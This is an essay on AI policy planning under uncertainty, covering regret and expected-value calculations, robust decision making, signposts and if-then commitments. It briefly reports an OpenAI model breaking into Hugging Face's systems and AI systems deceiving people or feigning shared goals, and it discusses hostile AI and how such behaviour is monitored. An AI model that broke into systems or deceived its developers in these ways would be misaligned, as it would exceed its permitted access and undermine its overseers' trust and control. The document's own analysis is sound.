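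The question is useful even before 2027 is over. The ministry's three figures imply an 8.5 per cent chance that an insurer will do this. If forecasters with good records say 20 per cent, at least one of the figures must be wrong. If the staff kept the 30 and 5 per cent figures, they would have to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60 per cent. They would probably conclude instead that insurers might hand claims to quite ordinary AI, and look for a better sign of rapid progress.

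The weak point is the link between the event and the scenario. The forecasters' 20 per cent can go into a record of scored forecasts, but nobody can check the ministry's 30 and 5 per cent that way, because the world will follow only one path. Scoblic and Tetlock's method therefore makes part of the ministry's reasoning testable and requires the ministry to write down the rest.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried a similar combination for AI. They wrote four scenarios set in 2030, then asked technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters specific questions. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative. A ministry that wanted reliable numbers would have to question a larger group for several years, until it knew whose forecasts had been accurate.

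## How can one plan be tested against several worlds?

Planners who have settled on a few worlds still have to choose a policy, and usually no policy is best in all of them. The following table illustrates this with an invented example. A government must decide in 2026 what to do about advanced AI. It can wait, build state capacity by hiring engineers and inspectors who can test AI systems, or put strict limits on what developers may train and release. AI progress may slow, continue or take off. The figures are benefits minus costs, in arbitrary units.

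| Policy | Slow | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Build state capacity | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Strict limits | 2 | 6 | 6 |

A very cautious minister might compare only the policies' worst results, which are −20, 0 and 2, and choose strict limits. But in the slow world, strict limits would yield 8 units less than waiting. Regret, which Wack used to judge whether Shell might prepare too early, measures such losses. A policy's regret in a world is the highest benefit any policy achieves there minus the policy's own benefit. The highest benefits are 10, 8 and 6.

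| Policy | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 26 | 26 |
| Build state capacity | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Strict limits | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Building capacity has the smallest worst-case regret. It is the best policy in only one world, but it is never far behind the best policy in the others, so it is a robust plan.

The statistician L. J. Savage described this rule of minimising the worst regret. Under the rule, adding a policy that nobody intends to choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose an adviser adds a worldwide halt to AI development, with benefits of −10, 0 and 12. The best result in a take-off is now 12, so the regret there rises to 12 for building capacity and 6 for strict limits. The largest regret for strict limits is still 8, so they become the new choice, even though the benefits of the original policies have not changed.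 Planners should therefore compare only policies they could adopt. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, add that the rule can give too much weight to unlikely disasters.

### When do the probabilities matter?

A government willing to assign probabilities to the worlds can multiply a plan's benefit in each world by that world's probability and add the results. With probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, building capacity has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2.

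| Policy | Slow 50%, continued 40%, take-off 10% | Slow 20%, continued 40%, take-off 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4.6 | −4.4 |
| Build state capacity | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Strict limits | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Strict limits are the best option under the second set of probabilities. If the chance of continued progress stays at 40 per cent, they become better than building capacity once the chance of a take-off passes about 37 per cent. Two officials who put that chance at 10 and 30 per cent can therefore agree on the policy without settling their disagreement about AI.

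By the same arithmetic, waiting is the best policy only if the chance of the slow world is more than two in three and the chance of a take-off is less than about 9 per cent. An official who recommends waiting should be able to defend both figures.

### What is it worth to know which world is coming?

Suppose the government could learn for certain which world was coming before it decided. It would wait in the slow world, build capacity if progress continued, and impose limits before a take-off. Under the first set of probabilities, the expected value would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.8. That is 1.6 more than the 7.2 expected from building capacity without that knowledge, so no study of AI's future can be worth more than 1.6 units to this decision. A study that showed only whether progress would slow would be worth 1.0, and one that showed only whether a take-off was coming would be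 worth 0.6.

Suppose the staff split the slow world into one where developers run short of data and one where investors lose interest. If waiting is best in both, the government doesn't need to know which is coming to make this choice. The distinction might still be useful to the finance ministry if it would act on it, since a collapse in share prices would cut tax revenue.

Evidence is rarely certain. A signpost might appear in 80 per cent of take-offs but also, as a false alarm, in 10 per cent of other futures. If the government builds capacity and switches to strict limits when the signpost appears, it gains 6 units in the 8 per cent of all futures where a take-off follows the signpost, an average gain of 0.48. But it loses 6 units in the 5 per cent of futures where progress is slow and the alarm is false, and 2 units in the 4 per cent where progress merely continues and the alarm is false,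 an average loss of 0.38. The signpost is therefore worth only 0.10. Cutting false alarms to 2 per cent would raise its value to 0.40, while catching every take-off without reducing false alarms would raise it only to 0.22. When the world a government fears is unlikely, preventing false alarms can matter more than catching every case.

### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Three scenarios leave out most of what could happen. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called *robust decision making* to test a plan against many more. Analysts use a computer to search thousands of futures for ones where the plan fails, then improve the plan and search again. Their example was how to keep economic growth in the twenty-first century from ruining the environment.

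They began by listing the actions governments could take, the uncertainties outside governments' control, the measures of success, and the relationships connecting them. They modeled the relationships by adapting Wonderland, a simple computer model of population, output and pollution in a rich North and a poorer South. They used four measures of success. Some covered only the North and others the whole world, and some gave weight to the environment. People with different values could then look for a plan that did well by all four, without first agreeing on which measure was right.

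The first 16 plans were fixed policies to speed up the fall in pollution per unit of output. One of them, "Slight Speed-Up", sped it up by one percentage point a year. Lempert and colleagues tried it in three futures based on the worlds named Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions in an existing scenario set. It did well in all three, by all four measures.

They then created a grid of 121 futures by varying how fast the economy grew and how fast pollution per unit of output fell. By the measure that counted the whole world and its environment, Slight Speed-Up failed badly wherever the economy grew faster than this pollution rate fell. The Barbarization future lay just outside this region, so the plan would have failed there too under slightly different assumptions. A planner who tested only the three named worlds would have adopted the plan.

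This is a good argument against relying on a few named worlds, though the test put them at a disadvantage. Lempert and colleagues reduced each detailed story to a few numbers in a simple model, and the three futures lay close together on the grid. A set chosen to cover more of the grid would have exposed the weakness sooner.

None of the 16 fixed policies was robust, so the team tried plans that adapt. "No Increase" set a pollution target for 2010, and governments adjusted their policies each year to meet it. The plan looked robust until a computer search found the future in which it performed worst. In that future, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and sticking to the target wrecked the South's economy. The next plan, "Safety Valve", kept the target but relaxed it whenever the cost passed 1 per cent of a region's output.

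Safety Valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, the South grew quickly, pollution rose unchecked and epidemics killed much of the population, though no other plan did well there either. The team stopped improving the plan there and calculated how likely the 51 futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would raise their combined chance from about 2 per cent to roughly 18. Politicians could then discuss whether they believed the 51 futures were that likely, which is easier than judging the likelihood of every combination of growth, technology and population.

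Finally, the team asked colleagues to suggest surprises, and they proposed an epidemic, a technological breakthrough, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and does not care about nature. The breakthrough had the largest effect, and even then each failure had to be five times as likely as any other future. Lempert and colleagues admit that with more time, their experts could probably have suggested something that cast real doubt on Safety Valve.

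The 2 per cent is a share of computer runs, and it would change if the analysts allowed faster growth or higher costs. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* argues more generally that analysts who avoid probabilities still make assumptions about the range of each uncertain factor and whether the factors are independent. A model also can't reveal kinds of failure that its builders left out.

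### Finding the worlds that break a plan

A list of 51 failures is hard for a minister to use. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert addressed this in 2010 with *scenario discovery*, in which an algorithm searches for simple conditions that most of the failures share, and those conditions become the scenario. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines such scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy misses its goals. Scenario discovery reverses the usual order, in which planners write the worlds first and then test the plan.

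Suppose the invented government tests its capacity plan in 1,000 futures and the plan fails in 100. The online guide *Scenario discovery* describes an algorithm called PRIM, which looks for "boxes", or ranges of a few factors that contain many failures. It starts with all 1,000 futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the range of one factor, so that failures make up a growing share of the futures that remain. It might end with the futures in which AI capability doubles in under five months and hiring inspectors takes over two years.

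If that box contains 80 futures and the plan fails in 60 of them, the box's *coverage* is 60 per cent, because it includes 60 of the 100 failures. Its *density* is 75 per cent, because the plan fails in 60 of the 80 futures inside. Adding a third condition, that developers refuse to share test results, might shrink the box to 50 futures with 45 failures. Density would rise to 90 per cent, but coverage would fall to 45 per cent, and officials would have one more condition to remember.

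Someone has to choose between such boxes. Slides by Lempert (2016) reproduce the trade-off from the 2010 paper, which looked for conditions that would make an American renewable energy target expensive. In later slides, Lempert (2020) has analysts and policymakers pick the boxes that best suit their decision. Choosing worlds therefore still takes judgement, even with a computer, but people can see how many failures they are ignoring.

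Water managers have made good use of these methods. In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, Groves and Lempert (2007) derived scenarios for California's water supply from many runs of a computer model. Groves and colleagues (2008) looked for the conditions in which an existing urban water plan was most vulnerable, and used workshops to build the model and discuss the risks with the people responsible. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams in the American West, used robust decision making in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. The method suits rivers well because engineers can check their models against decades of measurements.

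### Testing AI policies

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, reviews several ways to test AI strategies across futures. In one example, Hua and Belfield examined whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI developed. Their five factors, including the speed of development and the number of leading developers, gave 486 combinations. This was too many to reason through, so they considered each factor separately.

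However, studying one factor at a time can miss how factors change one another's effects. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would rather have AGI in 20 years than in five, because safety work takes time. If AGI turns out to be easy to make safe, the same person might want it sooner.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* uses three worlds that differ in how hard it is to make AI safe. The company's strategy is to develop better ways to make systems safe and better ways to measure how safe they are. If safety is impossible to achieve, work on making systems safe fails, but work on measuring safety could provide the evidence to convince others that it is impossible. This is a reasonable argument that measuring safety is useful in all three worlds. It doesn't show that Anthropic's strategy as a whole is robust, because calculating regret requires comparing the strategy with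 alternatives, and an obvious alternative is not to build more capable systems.

Planners also need to choose carefully the period over which they measure success. A policy that held the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year might look excellent in a plan for 2030, but Convergence Analysis points out that the same annual risk compounds to about 63 per cent over 100 years.

To apply robust decision making fully to AI, analysts would need a model of how capability, adoption and law affect one another. Experts disagree about those links, so a department would do better to run several rival models than to trust one. It could start with a spreadsheet. The results would not reliably show how often a plan fails, but they could reveal a combination of conditions that nobody had thought to write a scenario about. Scenario scrutiny could then help staff work out, step by step, how the plan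 would fail under those conditions.

### Deciding later on the Thames

A government can sometimes choose its plan in stages. In *adaptive pathways*, planners map several sequences of actions and agree in advance what would make them switch from one to another. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan for protecting London from tidal floods, which the Environment Agency and its partners published in 2012. The Thames Barrier's designers planned for it to have a useful life of 60 years, based on what they knew about the climate in the early 1970s. According to GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024), a major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years to carry out.

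Nobody knew in 2012 how high the sea would be in 2100. If the agency built for the highest estimate, it might waste billions of pounds, but if it waited until the barrier was too low, it would be decades late. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how to find the right time to decide. Planners choose an indicator, such as sea level at Southend, and a threshold at which the existing defences will no longer be good enough. They estimate when the indicator will reach the threshold, then subtract the time needed to plan and build, plus a margin for uncertainty. The result is the *decision point*, also called a trigger point.

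Suppose a river wall will be high enough until the sea has risen another 18 centimetres, and a new one takes 15 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 3.6 millimetres a year, it will rise that far in 50 years, so the decision can wait 35. If the rise speeds up to 6 millimetres a year, the decision can wait only 15.

Such changes do happen. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, found that the sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018.

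The number of times the barrier closes each year is a less reliable signpost. The agency wants to keep the average to 50, since frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. Staff closed it 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but only two other years since 1982 had more than ten closures, and there was still no statistically significant increase. A planner who looked only at the 50 closures would have wrongly concluded that London had run out of time. Staff also close the barrier when the river is high or when they aren't sure of the forecast, so the number depends partly on their own rules.

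The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The Environment Agency's first review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found changes broadly in line with the plan and left the dates unchanged. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the larger changes that the second review led to.

| Action | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 plan |
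|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency learned as much from the reviews about how long it needs to act as about how fast the sea was rising. The last date stayed the same, but the agency now allows 30 years between the decision and the working barrier, up from 20, and 10 to 15 years for planning downstream defences, up from 5.

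Keeping options open costs money. Ramsbottom and Reeder want planners to reserve land for defences that London may never need and to build foundations that can carry higher walls. The 2012 plan favoured two options for the barrier, but the agency has since found that the costs and benefits of all the options are much closer, and it is keeping them all open until it decides.

### How to write a signpost for AI

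The invented government could do the same by building capacity now and bringing in strict limits if it sees signs of a take-off. It would need to write the signpost down in enough detail that officials couldn't later argue about whether it had appeared.

| Part of the signpost | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | An AI system completes half of a set of unpublished research projects that each take an expert a month |
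| Who measures it | A state laboratory that can test systems before their release |
| Confirmation | A second team gets the same result with different projects |
| Chance of seeing it | 80% in a take-off, 2% in the other worlds |
| Action | The minister brings limits into force under a law that parliament has already passed |
| Replacement | The laboratory writes harder projects once any system completes 80% of the set |

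Planners can easily leave out the agreed action, but without it, reaching the signpost only starts another debate. AI companies' safety policies link capability thresholds to actions in a similar way. The last row would be unnecessary for a tide gauge, but AI tests go out of date quickly. In early 2024, a four-hour software task would have seemed a bold threshold for a take-off, since it was 60 times as long as the tasks METR found leading systems could manage. By February 2026, leading systems could manage 12-hour tasks, and the world still might not have been heading for a take-off.

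A test can also *saturate*, meaning that the best systems score too high to be told apart. If the longest task in a test takes a person 20 hours and an AI system completes nearly everything, the system's real limit could be 30 hours or 3,000. The government would lose its measurement just when it needed to distinguish continued progress from a take-off. Percentage scores have a ceiling of 100. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, so no later system could beat it by more than 25.5 points, however capable it was.

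Other indicators don't saturate but are hard to measure. Suppose the government had chosen a doubling in the speed of a company's AI progress as its sign of a take-off. METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic was right at that threshold, but the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could have been well below the threshold or well above it. Outsiders couldn't determine which, because Anthropic had redacted some of the evidence.

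It would be sensible for the government to use several indicators that are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason, such as its own secret test, the speed of research inside companies, and what businesses let AI do unsupervised. Requiring two out of three would reduce false alarms, provided that one error, such as leaked test questions, couldn't affect them all.

### The cost of waiting for a sign

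London can wait five years between reviews because the sea rises by a few millimetres a year. The decision-point calculation is much less reassuring for AI. Suppose the government wants strict limits in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and that it needs 18 months to pass a law and hire inspectors.

| Task length doubles every | Growth in 18 months | Task length at which the government must decide | Decision point, counted from February 2026 |
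|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 times | 27 hours | 8 months later |
| 4 months | 23 times | 7 hours | 3 months earlier |

The seven-month figure comes from the OECD's path of continued progress, and the four-month figure from the forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2026. AI could handle 12-hour software tasks in February, so the government either had most of a year left or was already late. Waiting to see which rate was right would have used up much of that time. The threshold of a month is invented, and software tasks are only a rough guide to danger, but any threshold would raise the same problem when preparations take as long as several doublings.

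The government can gain time by preparing before any sign appears. If it had already passed the law and hired the inspectors, it might need only six months to bring in limits. At the faster rate, it could then wait until AI reached about 57 hours, some nine months after February. The original table leaves out this benefit of building capacity because it treats the three policies as final choices. Building capacity lets a government impose strict limits later, when it might otherwise be too late.

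Delay also changes how much proof the government should require before acting. In the earlier example, confirming the signpost with a second test cut false alarms from 10 to 2 per cent and raised its value from 0.10 to 0.40. But if the second test takes so long that limits achieve only 2 units in a take-off instead of 6, the confirmed signpost is worth 0.08, and the government would do slightly better to act on the first result.

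The government could avoid some of this conflict by delaying the system's release for three months after the first result, while the second team repeats the test. A false alarm would then delay only one developer, which would do far less harm than permanent limits on the whole industry. The delay would be most useful for models that anyone can download, because their release can't be undone.

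## Can AI planning do without a shared set of worlds?

A government can write a signpost for a take-off only after it has named a take-off as a world it might face. Planners could try to avoid agreeing on a list of worlds by preparing society for shocks of every kind, tying rules to what AI systems can do in tests, or using an economic model with adjustable numbers.

### What a shared set would add

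Suppose the labour ministry plans for slow AI progress and the finance ministry plans for a take-off. The labour ministry trains thousands of clerks in accounting software, while the finance ministry draws up a budget that assumes those clerks' jobs no longer exist. Each plan makes sense on its own, and nobody may notice the conflict because each ministry describes its assumptions in its own words. If both had to report how their plans fare in the same few worlds, the conflict would be obvious. This is what the Government Office for Science means by a shared baseline.

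A shared set of worlds would also make research easier to compare. If one think tank finds that banning open models prevents attacks and another finds that a ban entrenches monopolies, a reader can't tell whether they disagree about the ban's effects or assume different futures. Climate researchers avoid much of this confusion by running the same pathways through many models, but a misreading of one pathway, RCP8.5, spread just as widely.

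Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that AI strategists need scenarios because neither experts nor forecasters can tell them what is coming. He cites a large survey in which AI researchers disagreed widely and gave different answers when the wording of a question changed. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that began in 2019, the forecasts barely beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic found a somewhat better record on other AI questions, with a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent. In another tournament, superforecasters and specialists argued for months about extinction from AI, and neither side changed its view much.

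This is good evidence that forecasts about AI are weak, but it doesn't show that scenarios lead to better strategies. Katzke treats forecasts and scenarios as complementary. Few strategies work in every scenario, so planners eventually have to ask which scenarios are more likely, and forecasters can use the scenarios to decide which questions are worth answering.

He builds scenarios from *strategic parameters*, a term he takes from Matthijs Maas. These are features of the world that largely determine which policies are necessary or workable, such as when transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. A parameter can be fixed for one planner and a choice for another. For example, an insurer has to take the readiness of workers as given, while the labour ministry can act to change it.

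Katzke also says that no set of parameters is correct for every purpose. His argument therefore supports scenario planning more strongly than it supports one set of worlds for everyone. But it suggests that planners could at least share a definition of each parameter. If every ministry meant the same thing by "slow progress", the labour ministry could combine it with firms' willingness to use AI, and the foreign ministry could combine it with cooperation between governments. Their worlds would differ, but readers could still compare the ones with slow progress.

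### Resilience as a substitute

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, want governments to favour policies that help whichever picture of AI is right. They themselves expect AI to matter as much as electricity and to spread about as slowly, as they explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

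The usage figures are old by AI standards. The argument behind them is stronger because it holds even if AI itself improves quickly. A company still has to turn a new method into a product, and other companies have to change how they work before they benefit. Mistakes slow the process further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

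Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will soon reconcile people who hold this view with those who fear superintelligence. They reject probabilities for AI catastrophes, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also argue against compromise, because a measure that helps in one future can do harm in the other. Instead, they recommend *resilience*, which means acting now to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They divide resilience policies into four groups and call the first three "no regret".

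| Policies | Examples | Likely value in a take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Small if events take only months |
| Building capacity | Government expertise, transparency rules, research on risks | High, if the work is finished in time |
| Preparing specific defences | Early warnings, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | High while people can still act on a warning |
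| Spreading AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Possibly negative |

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that the policies in the last row could make a superintelligence harder to control.

A policy that does some good in every world can still be a poor use of a limited budget, so "no regret" is too generous a name for it in Wack and Savage's sense of regret. Suppose a resilience programme is worth 6 units if AI is a normal technology and 2 in a take-off, while spending the same money on protecting AI laboratories from theft is worth 1 and 10. The resilience programme helps in both worlds, but its regret in a take-off is 8, because protecting the laboratories would have been worth 8 units more.

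Resilience is also less useful in a take-off because it depends on recovering from a failure and learning from it. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, regulators could introduce new curbs on trading because the market opened again the next day. If a hostile AI controlled the systems people needed to recover, there might be no second attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people will keep control of important decisions and that sudden leaps in AI's effects are implausible, but that reply is itself a claim about which world is coming.

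Narayanan and Kapoor do use a small set of worlds. In one, AI is a normal technology, and in the other it is a potentially uncontrollable superintelligence. They sort policies by how each would work in both. A government can protect whistleblowers or hire people who understand AI without choosing between the two, but it has to choose before it restricts who can build powerful AI, for example through licences or export controls on chips. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such limits partly for reasons that apply in either world. Training gets cheaper, which makes the limits harder to enforce, and relying on a few developers means that one leak or flaw can do a great deal of damage. Yet they accept that the same limits might seem necessary to someone who expects superintelligence.

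For now, they would cautiously spread AI more widely and be ready to change course. That works for competition policy, which a later government can reverse, but it works badly for open models because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Governments have also been slow to pay for resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight institute, Narayanan and Kapoor blame this partly on a slow, rigid federal government and partly on politics, since rules for AI companies are easier to justify than changes to wider society. General preparedness has no deadline, so a finance ministry might more readily fund preparation for a named future with a date, whatever other faults such a scenario has.

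### Rules that wait for a capability

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI system gains a certain capability, and to delay the system until they are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example concerns someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. If an AI's advice would give that person more than, say, a 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, the AI has crossed a "tripwire". The developer must then ensure that users can't get the advice and terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model.

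The rule is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on when, or whether, such an AI will exist. Suppose the safeguards cost 5 units and prevent 20 units of harm if the capability arrives, but are useless otherwise. Testing for the capability costs 0.5 units. One official puts the chance of the capability arriving by 2030 at 60 per cent, and another puts it at 5 per cent.

| Policy | Expected value at 60% | Expected value at 5% |
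|---|---|---|
| Install the safeguards now | 7.0 | −4.0 |
| Test, and install them only if the capability arrives | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| The same, but 2 of the 5 units must be spent in advance | 7.7 | −1.65 |

The two officials would disagree about immediate safeguards, but both can accept the commitment in the second row. They cannot agree on the third row. Protecting a data centre from foreign spies may take years, so the developer has to start before any test gives the signal. The sceptical official will not pay for that, so the two are back to arguing about which world is coming.

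The "if" is also hard to measure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that tests can show that a system has at least a certain ability, but not that it has no more, because a better prompt or extra tools may reveal an ability that the testers missed. Karnofsky accepts that nobody can fully rule out a dangerous capability, and suggests acting when tests indicate that the tripwire is near. How close a system should get before anyone acts depends on how fast AI is improving, which is the first thing most sets of AI worlds try to describe.

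Voluntary commitments can also hide an assumption about competition. Karnofsky suggests that they could include an escape clause releasing a developer if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building something more capable. The same test result would then lead to a pause in a world with one careful leader but not in a world with a reckless competitor, so a regulator relying on the commitment needs to know which world it is in.

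Karnofsky also says that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small events. The slow loss of clerical jobs is an example of gradual harm, because no single AI system crosses a threshold when the losses become a problem.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause development if AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI systems have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. This is a weak argument for a pause, since anyone can write a trigger after the event, but a better one for writing triggers early, because people get used to each new capability once it arrives.

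Some researchers want a broader version for public policy. In 2024, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described their proposal for a blueprint that would pair possible conditions, including harms AI has already caused, with suitable responses. Such a blueprint is already close to a taxonomy of worlds.

### What happened to OpenAI's thresholds

By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks that provided for a pause if a model's abilities got ahead of its safeguards. The companies wrote these rules themselves and could change them. Under OpenAI's framework, staff could keep developing a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, was no worse than "high", the level below "critical".

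OpenAI reached this threshold, or came close, in August 2026. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It also cited a recent incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met a new security standard. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

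The company gave up time and money, so the threshold had some practical effect. But the break-in shortly before might have led to much the same pause without any threshold. OpenAI also decided for itself which work was safe enough to continue, while revising the document that was supposed to set the rules for that decision.

A much smaller if-then rule at OpenAI shows where the method works best. When monitoring software reports that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Nobody needs a scenario for this, because pausing takes minutes and an unnecessary pause does little harm.

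In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, made a similar proposal eight days later. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they mentioned another pause, in September, and how it had put them at a disadvantage to competitors. Common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind.

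They would base the limit partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 8 on (geometric) average, its perplexity is 8. The figure depends on how the developer splits the text into pieces. A model that gives a whole word a probability of 1 in 16 has a perplexity of 16 on that word. If another model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, though it gives the whole word the same probability.

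Pachocki acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limit, and Pachocki did not say where the limit should be set, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

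A limit on general ability still depends on a view of the future, even though it doesn't require a scenario about hackers or biological weapons. Pachocki wants such a limit because he thinks that AI could speed up its own development from 2027 and that monitoring might not keep up. A company that expected slow progress would have little reason to accept the limit.

### A model with adjustable numbers

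A named world fixes the speed of progress at one of a few levels, while a mathematical model can use any speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built such a model of the world economy, called *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which allow AI to do a larger share of the tasks that people do. The economy then produces more, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

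Users can change many inputs, including how much computing power full automation would take, how much progress research yields and how costly it is to build data centres quickly. To make automation rapid instead of gradual, a user mainly reduces one number, the "FLOP gap", which is the extra computing power AI needs to go from doing some tasks to doing all of them.

The labour ministry could use a model of this kind to find the speed of automation at which a two-year course would be out of date by the time students finished it. That speed would again divide futures into two classes, one in which the course works and one in which it doesn't. Any yes-or-no decision divides a continuous scale in this way, so the model helps the ministry draw a boundary between worlds but doesn't remove the need for one.

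The GATE model also gives users a small set of scenarios to choose from. These are ready-made bundles of settings, such as the median, the 5th percentile or the 95th percentile of published estimates. A user might mistake the 5th-percentile bundle for a future with a 5 per cent chance. If just three of its settings were independent, the chance that all three would be at or below their 5th percentiles would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

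Changing GATE's settings cannot restore most of what it leaves out. In the model, a single imaginary planner makes all investment decisions for the good of society, so there are no rival companies or countries. Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, writes in *GATE review* that this restricts the policy questions the model can be used to answer. A competition authority could not use it to compare one dominant developer with five. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and technological progress outside AI. It ranks tasks only by complexity, so it cannot represent the labour ministry's case of capable office AI and clumsy robots.

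Another problem for the labour ministry is that GATE omits retraining and the search for a new job, which the ministry wants to plan. Workers in the model who lose their tasks to AI either move smoothly to other work or leave the labour force for good. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

GATE also assumes a future world without naming it, one in which AI can eventually automate every task. Users can delay this by raising the computing power it requires. They can also switch on uncertainty, which makes the model's imaginary planner consider the possibility that automation levels off permanently below 100 per cent. But this never happens in the model, because its builders kept full automation as the true outcome.

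This assumption probably explains much of the model's most striking result, its very fast growth. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent rate of about 3 per cent a year, or about 6 to 60 per cent. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 3.5 per cent even if AI progress was rapid. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch's staff say they were surprised by how reliably very fast growth appeared. But changing the model's settings could not show whether such growth would also appear in a model with competing firms or with tasks that AI never learns. Epoch AI says the results are not its forecasts and that the general patterns are more trustworthy than the numbers.

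A finance ministry setting a tax on AI hardware or a subsidy for research can learn more from such a model than from a few stories, because it needs to choose an amount. For competition policy, treaties or retraining, it would have to start from worlds that differ in who controls AI and what AI can do.

### What opponents could agree on

The best evidence on how much policy can do without agreed worlds comes from people with opposite expectations. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. He and some of the others had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop that July, and were surprised to find none.

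All of them want more research on *alignment*, making AI behave as people intend, but none would rely on it as the only defence. They would not give present AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also want governments to hire people who can follow the technology and to watch for any company secretly using AI to make very rapid progress. They agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

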